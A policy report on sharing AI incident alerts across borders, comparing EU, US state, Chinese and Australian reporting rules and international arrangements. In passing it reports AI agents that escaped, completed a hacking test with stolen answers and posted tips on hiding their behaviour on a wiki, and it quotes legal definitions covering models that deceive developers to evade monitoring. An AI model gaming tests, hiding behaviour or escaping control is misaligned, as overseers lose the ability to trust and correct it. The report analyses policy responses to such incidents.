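At the Paris meeting on AI safety in November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries the expertise of the British government's institute, Libnanews (2026) reported. British freedom of information law lets a department withhold information it received in confidence from an international organisation, but officials must weigh the public interest in releasing it.

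Britain is also the only country in the table with something close to a reciprocal channel. Under the 2020 trade agreement, the UK's national response team and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, are to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities on a voluntary and reciprocal basis. The AI Office could ask CERT-EU to forward a redacted alert through this channel without waiting for the new Digital Partnership.

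Japan's institute belongs to a public agency for information technology. A 2025 law lets the Japanese government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved, but sets no fines. In Paris, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for more exchange between countries on risk assessment, but stressed that they could monitor models in different ways. Japan would therefore probably accept European alerts more readily than European incident categories.

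Australia's planned AI regulator would be the first Australian body that clearly fits the AI Act's term "regulatory authority". Until it exists, the Australian Signals Directorate is the most practical recipient. Since 2024, Australian law has limited how the directorate and other agencies may use information that companies voluntarily give the directorate about a cyberattack, so that victims can ask for help without giving regulators evidence against them. This protection was not written for alerts from the EU, but the Australian government could promise them the same treatment in an arrangement.

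### China

China has the opposite problem to the United States. Its government can demand nearly anything from a Chinese AI company, but Lee and Hedlin count at least four bodies that share supervision: the cyberspace administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the state planning commission. Many of the best technical experts work in private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. So far, the government has sent officials from the cyberspace administration and the planning commission to the laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

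A precaution such as "turn off automatic maintenance" could go to China's national computer emergency team, which already deals with foreign teams. Details of the weakness should not go there until a fix exists. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report weaknesses in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and European governments have to assume that the security services can see what ministries receive. Many European officials would say the same about the US government, though less openly.

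The EU would also want information from China, because copies of Chinese open-weight models run on European computers. If a developer in Beijing found that its published model helped people attack power grids, the Chinese government might be the only one to know.

### Regional bodies

No regional body outside Europe appears to receive AI incident reports by law. Several have AI strategies, and some run cybersecurity networks that already pass on real warnings:

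- The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary guide to AI governance, and in October 2025 its leaders backed a regional AI safety network. ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team, which opened in Singapore in 2024, is more useful for alerts because it shares news of threats among national teams.
- The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024. Its cybersecurity convention, in force since 2023, encourages members to set up response teams and exchange information, but most of the 55 members have not ratified it.
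- The Organization of American States runs CSIRTAmericas, a network in which government response teams exchange alerts. It could carry a warning across Latin America, though it has no special role in AI.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024 that countries outside Europe can also join. The convention requires its parties to exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the duty applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline, so it would hardly help an engineer who has to act today.

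The cybersecurity networks do more than host discussions, but they depend on what national teams choose to share. They have no power over AI providers and lack the experts to judge whether a model caused an attack.

The more urgent a warning is, the stronger the case for the AI Office to send it directly to a country with no AI authority, rather than through a regional body. Sierra Leone, whose president took part in the Paris meeting, has a national cybersecurity centre whose staff can telephone the power company. If the alert went to the African Union in Addis Ababa instead, officials there would have to read it, work out which members were at risk and send it on, possibly outside office hours. Each step would add delay and another chance of a leak. The AI Act's limits on sending secrets to international organisations also favour direct alerts.

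A regional body is better at slower work, such as translating alerts, keeping the list of telephone numbers, running exercises and lending an expert to a team of five people. It could also negotiate one set of terms for its members' regulators to sign, which would spare the Commission dozens of separate negotiations. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, an African Union agency that tracks outbreaks, shows that members will support such a body when the need is clear. For AI, the Office should send alerts to the national team and copy the regional one.

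### The US–China channel

The best known of the new arrangements is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which each contain one sentence about the channel and differ mainly in whether they use "SI" or "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

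The main purpose seems to be to prevent misunderstanding. If American AI agents strayed into a Chinese power station, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline could help, although he says it's unclear how either side would convince the other. This reassurance requires much less information than a technical fix. The same article quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" at all, and whether it would cover a stolen model or a market crash.

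Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this.

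According to Lee and Hedlin, a more basic problem is that neither government reliably gets the information it would need to send. The EU is ahead of Washington here because the US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's reporting duty. However, the EU has no part in the channel and no right to a copy of what is sent through it.

### The Paris declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) comes closest to a promise to share alerts widely. In it, governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The declaration came out of a meeting on 9 November, where President Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, most of them by video.

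The declaration's next paragraph is weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information on serious cyber and control incidents, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A government could sign this without ever sending a message. Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

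The declaration's phrase "material precursor signals of serious harm" would still be worth keeping in a stricter agreement, because it covers near misses and applies to sharing between companies as well as between governments.

Sources disagree on who signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. It omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders attended, as named in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch government may have counted attendance as signing. The declaration is open to new signatures. France, Finland and the Netherlands appear on both lists, but the EU itself is on neither. The United States,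 China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting.

### Canada's board and the EU's diplomacy

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations to governments. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that the new board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December he called the need for it urgent but did not say whether anyone had definitely agreed to create it (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). The proposal does not yet commit anyone to share information, and testing models before release is different from passing on warnings afterwards.

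American, Chinese and European officials all take part in the Financial Stability Board, partly because it can't bind any of them. This feature would also suit a body that shares AI alerts. The Board runs regular exercises with the International Monetary Fund on unlikely but severe risks, and an AI board could do the same with hypothetical incidents.

The EU is trying several routes at once. In her annual speech on 16 September, von der Leyen committed the EU to joint work on early warning with Canada, Britain and other partners, according to *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (Help Net Security, 2026). A week later, 20 countries issued a statement at the UN that asked members to explore an international institution for AI. The tasks quoted in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) were setting standards, enabling verification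 and convening states when models cross capability thresholds, and did not include receiving incident reports. The EU backed the initiative, which Finland and Norway led, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). On the day of the statement, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

No G7, G20 or UN agreement so far requires one government to send another an AI alert. EU ministers again called for a global safety agreement on 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report. EU leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, four days after the American Force's recommendations are due. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and plans to put AI high on the agenda. If Washington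 adopts a reporting duty, that would be a good time to ask for an exchange of alerts, a much smaller request than a global pact.

### The EU as a relay

Until then, the EU is better placed than most to pass warnings on. Companies must report to it by law, whereas the Paris declaration and the American practices depend on goodwill. In principle, it also hears from both American and Chinese providers, since both sell models in Europe. But it may not learn of incidents much earlier than the public does. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission had at most a day's lead. For now, the EU's right to question companies is more useful to other countries than any early knowledge it has.

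Governments will also question the Commission's motives for sending alerts. It fines AI companies, most of them American, while seeking the €500 billion or more that it says Europe needs for "tech sovereignty". If the Commission sent Brazil an alert telling it to switch off an American agent, the provider could lose sales, and the White House might see the alert as a trade measure. The Commission could reduce that suspicion by publishing its criteria for sending alerts before it needs them, and by warning Washington and the provider no later than anyone else. It would also have to treat a fault at the French company Mistral the same way, and until it has done so once, American officials have no particular reason to believe that it will.

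Sharing alerts with rivals is harder, because American companies would object strongly if the Commission described their weaknesses to Beijing, and Chinese companies would object just as much if reports reached the National Security Agency. In mid-November the US tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China opposed the move, so neither side is inclined to cooperate. For a country that the EU does not trust with secrets, the sensible rule is to send only what would do no damage if an attacker read it. In the power-operator example, the alert could still name the product and advise turning off one setting, which is most of what a Chinese grid operator would need.

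The lack of reciprocity may matter less than it seems. Unlike the EU's food law, the AI Act's confidentiality clause does not require reciprocity, and a warning is worth sending even if nothing comes back, because an agent that takes over computers in São Paulo can use them to attack Lisbon. Countries without a reporting law also have useful information to offer, since their cybersecurity teams hear from victims, while the AI Office hears mostly from providers. If the Australian government had told the Office about the Medicare breach as soon as Services Australia confirmed it, the Office could have asked OpenAI nine days before the public announcement whether the same agent had broken into anything in Europe.

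## Whether parallel regimes fragment global alerting

A provider that reports the power-operator incident to the AI Office might also have to report it in three American states. The extra filings would take time, but the differences in how the laws define an incident are a greater threat to global alerting. The same event can require a report to the AI Office within two days and no report to California. The laws also don't require the authority that receives a report to warn a country like Brazil.

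The number of reporting regimes is growing quickly. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will follow in January 2027. Australia is considering a reporting requirement, and Brazilian legislators have had a proposal before them since 2023. A similar Canadian bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

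### The rules side by side

The state entries in the two tables below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York document is the Assembly's copy of the bill that became the final RAISE Act. The Chinese entry relies on a summary by the Future of Life Institute, and the Australian entry relies on UA.News.

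| Regime | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | One of four harms, such as a death | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
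| New York | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | Illegal content and misuse by users | No fixed number of days | Cyberspace administration and other authorities | In force since 2023 |
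| Australia | Possibly misbehaving models and cyber incidents involving agents | Undecided | Undecided, but a new regulator is planned | Proposal |
| US agencies' practices | Control incidents and near misses | No binding deadline | CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the National Security Agency | Voluntary since October 2026 |

All three states also set a shorter deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The provider must disclose these within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

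| Regime | Secrecy | Where the report may go next |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Confidential by default | Foreign regulators, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California | Exempt from the public-records law | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies |
| New York | Exempt from the public-records law | "Other governmental entities", at the office's discretion |
| Illinois | Exempt from the public-records law | General Assembly, governor, federal government and state agencies |
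| China's generative AI rules | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia | Undecided | Undecided |
| US agencies' practices | Agencies can withhold trade secrets from the public | No known rule for sharing abroad |

Two of the start dates are easy to get wrong. The Illinois Act requires published safety frameworks and independent audits from 1 January 2028, but its incident-reporting duty starts a year earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes incident reports in a list that opens with "beginning January 1, 2028". California's statute contains no start date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's default rule.

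The Chinese rules in the table mainly concern what a model produces, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they are not directly tied to catastrophic events. Chinese cybersecurity law comes closer to covering such events. Since November 2025, it has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. This duty falls mostly on the victim of an attack, who may not know that a model caused it. Since October 2026, South Korea has also required certain online companies to report cyber incidents within 24 hours, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. India's telecoms regulator has drafted a duty for telecoms companies to report serious AI incidents.

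### What the American states count as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. It is any one of these events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
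- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

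This is a much higher bar than the EU's, which a single death or irreversible damage to one power operator can meet. The state laws also cover fewer models, since they start at 10^26 computing operations and the EU's presumption starts at 10^25. Their penalties are lower as well, and are unlikely to deter a company with billions in revenue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations.

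Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so only deception could qualify. The agents had used stolen answers to complete OpenAI's test, which might count as deceiving OpenAI, but they might simply have tried everything that worked. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, so the exception for tests of deception probably didn't apply. A materially increased catastrophic risk would be hardest to show, because the harm was so far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

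The German wiki might come closer to meeting the deception criterion, since the researchers found tips about hiding behaviour there, but someone would still have to connect a message board to a catastrophe. California's law was already in force when the agents were posting, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the state. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the first may give some indication of whether OpenAI did.

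The state laws are clearer than the AI Act about unreleased models. They apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a large enough model, and the official form includes a question about whether the incident involved the developer's internal use. If an experimental model escaped and killed someone, the developer could not avoid reporting the incident to California by arguing that the model was never on the market.

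### The power operator under each law

In the example, the provider learns of the damage at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 and must report it to the AI Office by 3 March. The state laws don't require a report, because nobody accessed the model's weights, nobody was injured, one operator's controllers cost far less than $1 billion, and the agent misread a file without deceiving anyone.

Now suppose that the blackout kills a patient on a ventilator and puts others in immediate danger, and that the provider learns this at the same time. The incident could then count as a loss of control that caused a death. The statutes don't define "loss of control", so the provider could argue that the agent had only made a mistake while using the permissions its customer gave it. If the provider accepts that it lost control, these are the deadlines:

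| Authority | Original facts | If the blackout kills someone and endangers others |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate police or safety authority | No duty under the state laws | Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 |
| AI Office | Wednesday 3 March | Wednesday 3 March |
| New York's office | No duty | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 |
| Illinois's agency and attorney general | No duty | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No duty | Tuesday 16 March |
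| CAISSI and the National Security Agency | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Brazilian authorities | No duty | No clear duty |

Telling the police on 2 March would not excuse the provider from reporting in New York two days later, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The provider would therefore have to make six disclosures by law and could make two more voluntarily. Under these rules, none of the eight would go to authorities in Brazil, Australia or China.

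The 24-hour rule gives less early warning than it appears to. The statutes apply it only to critical safety incidents, not to any accident that poses an imminent risk of death, as Fischer and Presta describe it. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already happened. If an agent were about to open the gates of a dam, the 24 hours would normally start only after the first injury, unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

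The wording about who should be told is more promising. The provider must notify an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and the statutes don't require it to be American. For a blackout in Europe, the natural recipient would be an authority in the affected member state, because a sheriff in Los Angeles could do nothing about it. If the same incident put lives at immediate risk in Brazil, a Brazilian authority would be appropriate too. However, a provider could read the words "as required by law" in the same provision as limiting the rule to disclosures that another law already requires. The legislators in Sacramento were presumably thinking of Californian police. Brief official guidance could settle the point and give countries without their own law something like a right to an urgent warning.

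### How fragmentation could harm an alert

Mismatched definitions do the most damage because they leave incidents unreported. If the provider has no duty to report in Illinois, officials there cannot warn the state's own power companies or anyone abroad. The lack of reports could also mislead other regulators. If an official in Brasília asked California and New York whether they had heard of a problem with the agent, both would truthfully say they had not.

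Unclear definitions can also cause over-reporting. In September 2018, four months after the EU's data protection law introduced the 72-hour rule for data breaches, the British regulator said its reporting line was receiving about 500 calls a week. About a third of the callers had nothing they needed to report. With about 70 people in its two most relevant teams, the AI Office would struggle to handle a similar volume.

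Duplicate filings during a crisis add little work, because the states require only the date, a short statement of what happened and the reasons the incident qualifies. Someone who has just written the EU report could produce these in about an hour.

Legal review would take longer, because to explain why a blackout qualifies, the provider would have to write that it lost control of its model and that someone died as a result. In Illinois that document goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalty. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims about ChatGPT's safety, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, so its lawyers have good reason to check the wording carefully.

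Incompatible formats matter mainly when one authority passes a report to another. The state laws do not require reports to include the model's name or a recommended precaution. If Illinois forwarded a report with only the required contents, the recipient might learn that an AI agent had damaged a power operator on 1 March, but not which agent it was or which setting to turn off.

Secrecy rules restrict the sharing of reports more directly. California and Illinois list the bodies to which officials may send a report, and neither list includes a foreign government or another state. The lists may not be exhaustive, but a careful official would treat them that way. The practical route from California to Brazil is therefore through the federal government, which would apply its own rules. New York allows sharing with "other governmental entities," which could include foreign ones. But its public-records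 exemption for the reports does not bind Brazil, so the New York office would want a promise of secrecy first.

Arnold and Llerena also object that some states restrict sharing of the regular summaries in which companies assess the risks of their own internal use of AI. These summaries may contain the earliest signs of trouble with an unreleased model. New York's sharing clause covers them, but California's covers only incident and whistleblower reports. Arnold and Llerena want American and allied authorities to exchange selected security information through Article 78(5) of the AI Act.

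New York could be a good partner for that. Its Department of Financial Services is a regulator, so it fits the Act's term "regulatory authorities" better than most safety institutes or California's emergency office do. The department has also signed cooperation agreements with foreign financial supervisors. An agreement between the Commission and one American state would be unusual, and the federal government might object, but it might be easier to reach than a federal agreement, since there is no federal reporting law.

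Some incidents fall outside every binding regime. If an AI agent breaks into a Brazilian ministry, copies nothing of value and hurts nobody, no law in the first table clearly requires a report. The same is true of most near misses. A model published by a Chinese developer may be especially hard to track, because China's generative AI rules focus on content and the developer may have no staff in Europe or the United States. In these cases Brazil depends on victims within the country to notice the incident.

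### Evidence from cybersecurity and banking

Companies in older fields have had overlapping reporting duties for years. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 22 federal agencies administered 45 separate requirements to report cyber incidents, and that agencies had proposed seven more. It recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a model deadline and a model form. That much paperwork can accumulate within one government, but nobody seems to have measured whether it delayed any warnings.

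A 2022 US law includes a form of mutual recognition between federal agencies. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, unless they have sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency in a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share reports. At the end of 2025, the cybersecurity agency had still not finished the rules needed to put the law into practice, and agreement between countries would probably not be faster.

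In 2025, a listed bank in New York that suffered a serious cyberattack had 36 hours to notify its federal regulator, 72 hours to notify the state's Department of Financial Services, and four business days to tell investors after deciding that the attack was material. The department has applied its 72-hour rule since 2017, so its new AI office belongs to an organisation with experience of handling rushed first reports. California's emergency office may not have that experience.

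The Financial Stability Board, the model for Canada's proposed AI board, has worked on this problem for cyber incidents. It published a common vocabulary in 2018, 16 recommendations for more consistent reporting in 2023, and a common reporting format in April 2025. The format has about 100 items of information, roughly half of them optional. Countries can use it without changing their deadlines or their definitions of a reportable incident. This is a modest result for seven years of work, but the format lets computers in one country read reports written for another.

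The EU went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. A bank sends one report on a major technology incident to one national authority. The first notice is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. The authority must then pass the details to the EU's financial supervisors and other bodies, including cybersecurity authorities where relevant. The bank does not have to file again under NIS2.

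This is the closest existing model for global AI alerting, since the company reports once and the authorities forward the report. It works because one legislature could bind every authority in the chain. No legislature can bind all the regulators in Brussels, Albany and Brasília, so an international system would have to rely on agreements between them or on providers sending each regulator a copy.

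### What overlapping regimes add

Several reporting channels usually capture more incidents than one. Wei and Heim examined nine American industries with established safety reporting and found that eight had systems beyond independent databases. Aviation has one of the densest sets of systems, and the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions with wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. In a hospital study, emergency staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers reported others that the staff had missed.

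These examples support parallel AI regimes less than they seem to. The aviation programmes collect reports from different people, while the EU and the American states mostly collect them from the same provider. If OpenAI hasn't noticed that its agents are posting on a German wiki, a fourth law requiring OpenAI to report will not help. Aviation also has one agency that can combine the reports, and no authority does this for AI.

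All three states, however, must also accept incident reports from the public. It is unclear whether the AI Office's tools allow this for someone in Hugging Face's position. The state statutes don't limit reporting to residents, so a Brazilian engineer could presumably fill in California's form. Officials may review such reports but don't have to, and an engineer who has just lost a controller is unlikely to think of reporting it to California. Still, if the forms are easy to find, they could bring in information that providers lack.

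Overlapping laws also protect against the failure of any one of them. The state laws cover unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does, the AI Act covers smaller harms, and the voluntary American practices cover near misses. This protection was weak in 2026 because the incidents caused little provable harm, a gap that EU and California law share. It would probably work better in future cases involving a death or a damaged power station.

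The protection may not last, because California's law gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and Wiley Rein notes that the Trump administration wants national legislation to replace what it considers a fragmented patchwork of state laws. If Congress overrode the states without creating a federal reporting duty, the AI Office would become the only Western authority with a legal right to these reports. The patchwork complaint is somewhat exaggerated, at least for incidents, because the three states share a definition and differ mainly in deadlines and recipients.

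Parallel laws might also push companies towards the strictest rule. This seems likely for deadlines, because a provider that has told New York within 72 hours gains almost nothing by waiting until day 15 to tell California, especially when the two reports are nearly the same. The pressure is weaker for definitions. No state law pushes a provider to tell California about an incident that only the EU considers serious, and the provider's lawyers may advise against it.

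A company that applied one internal standard in every country would be better evidence of this pressure. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although most of them had accepted the incident rules in the EU's Code. OpenAI published a framework in September 2026, after its incidents had become news, so embarrassment may have influenced it more than the law did.

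Companies also have a channel that governments don't control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how the agreement works in practice. If it works well, a competitor in California could learn about the faulty agent before any authority in Brazil.

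### Shared fields

The simplest remedy would be a short list of facts that every authority asks for. The table compares the first report under the EU's Code with the minimum contents of a report in the three states.

| Information | EU first report | State report | Use to a Brazilian power operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Required | Required | How far back to check its logs |
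| Model involved | Required | Not listed | Whether its own agent is affected |
| What happened | Chain of events | Short statement | What damage to look for |
| Precautions | Required | Not listed | What to do today |
| Other countries at risk | Not listed | Not listed | Whether the warning concerns it |
| Involvement of internal use | Not listed | On the form | Whether the model is on sale at all |

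The states could close most of these gaps without new legislation, because the laws set only the minimum contents of the official form. New York's office can also write rules on additional reporting, including information after an incident, according to Wiley Rein. If the office added the model, the precautions and the countries at risk to its form, and used the Commission's field names, the provider in the example could copy its EU answers. The Commission would have to add the question about countries at risk to its template. Six or seven fields would be enough. The financial format has 100 items, which suits a bank that reports every year but not an AI company that may never have filed before.

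Another Illinois rule worth copying requires large developers to give the state three contact people, who must answer questions from the state agency "or other governmental entities". The state won't publish their details, but if it shared them with foreign cybersecurity teams on request, a Brazilian official would at least know whom to call.

Shared fields can't solve the problem of definitions, though, because even a perfect form is useless if the provider has no reason to fill it in.

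### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts a report made to another. All three states have a limited version of this, in which they can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own. Illinois also requires the federal document to include independent audits. None of the three can accept a report to the AI Office in this way, so transatlantic recognition would need new state laws.

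Under the clause, a company that has declared it will follow an approved federal guidance document violates state law if it departs from it. California or New York could therefore make the voluntary practices of October 2026 binding on companies that opt in, if the practices are strict enough. Illinois probably couldn't, because of its condition on audits.

Recognition saves companies work, but it can mean fewer authorities get the information. California's law, for example, allows a federal standard to qualify even if it does not require a report to the state. A warning system needs more recipients, so full recognition would often be wrong for alerts. It makes more sense for the long final report, which other countries rarely need within days.

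### Simultaneous filing

New York has a better approach. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the enacted bill, a developer that uses an approved federal standard must send the same reports to the state office at the same time. Providers could do the same in every country without waiting for a treaty. In the example, the provider would write one page by 3 March and send it to the AI Office, the three states, CAISSI and Brazil's cybersecurity team.

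This would also get around the mismatched definitions if, whenever a report was due anywhere, providers sent the short notice to every country where customers use the affected product. Legislators would not have to agree on what a serious incident is, because a provider would only have to recognise that it owed a report to someone.

American officials might reasonably object that this turns the EU's definition into a world standard. The rule would also produce some useless notices, since a recruitment tool's breach of EU equality law does not endanger anyone in Brazil. Limiting the rule to physical harm, damage to infrastructure and cyber intrusions would remove most of those. Because prosecutors could use the notice in court, it should cover only the product, the danger and the precaution, and leave cause and fault to the later reports.

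Australia is the best place to try it, since its government has not yet written its law. According to UA.News, the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed the Medicare breach. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting within set times, which could cover misbehaving models and cyber incidents involving agents. That requirement would have covered the Medicare breach, and probably the German wiki if the law applied to incidents abroad. The review also suggested considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to prevent harm, which is another reason to keep questions of fault out of the first notice.

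If Australia creates its own form and deadline, providers will have one more filing to make in the first days of an incident. If it instead accepts a copy of the EU report, adds the question about other countries, and requires the copy at the same time as the original, it would get the information as soon as the EU does. Brazil could later adopt the same few clauses.
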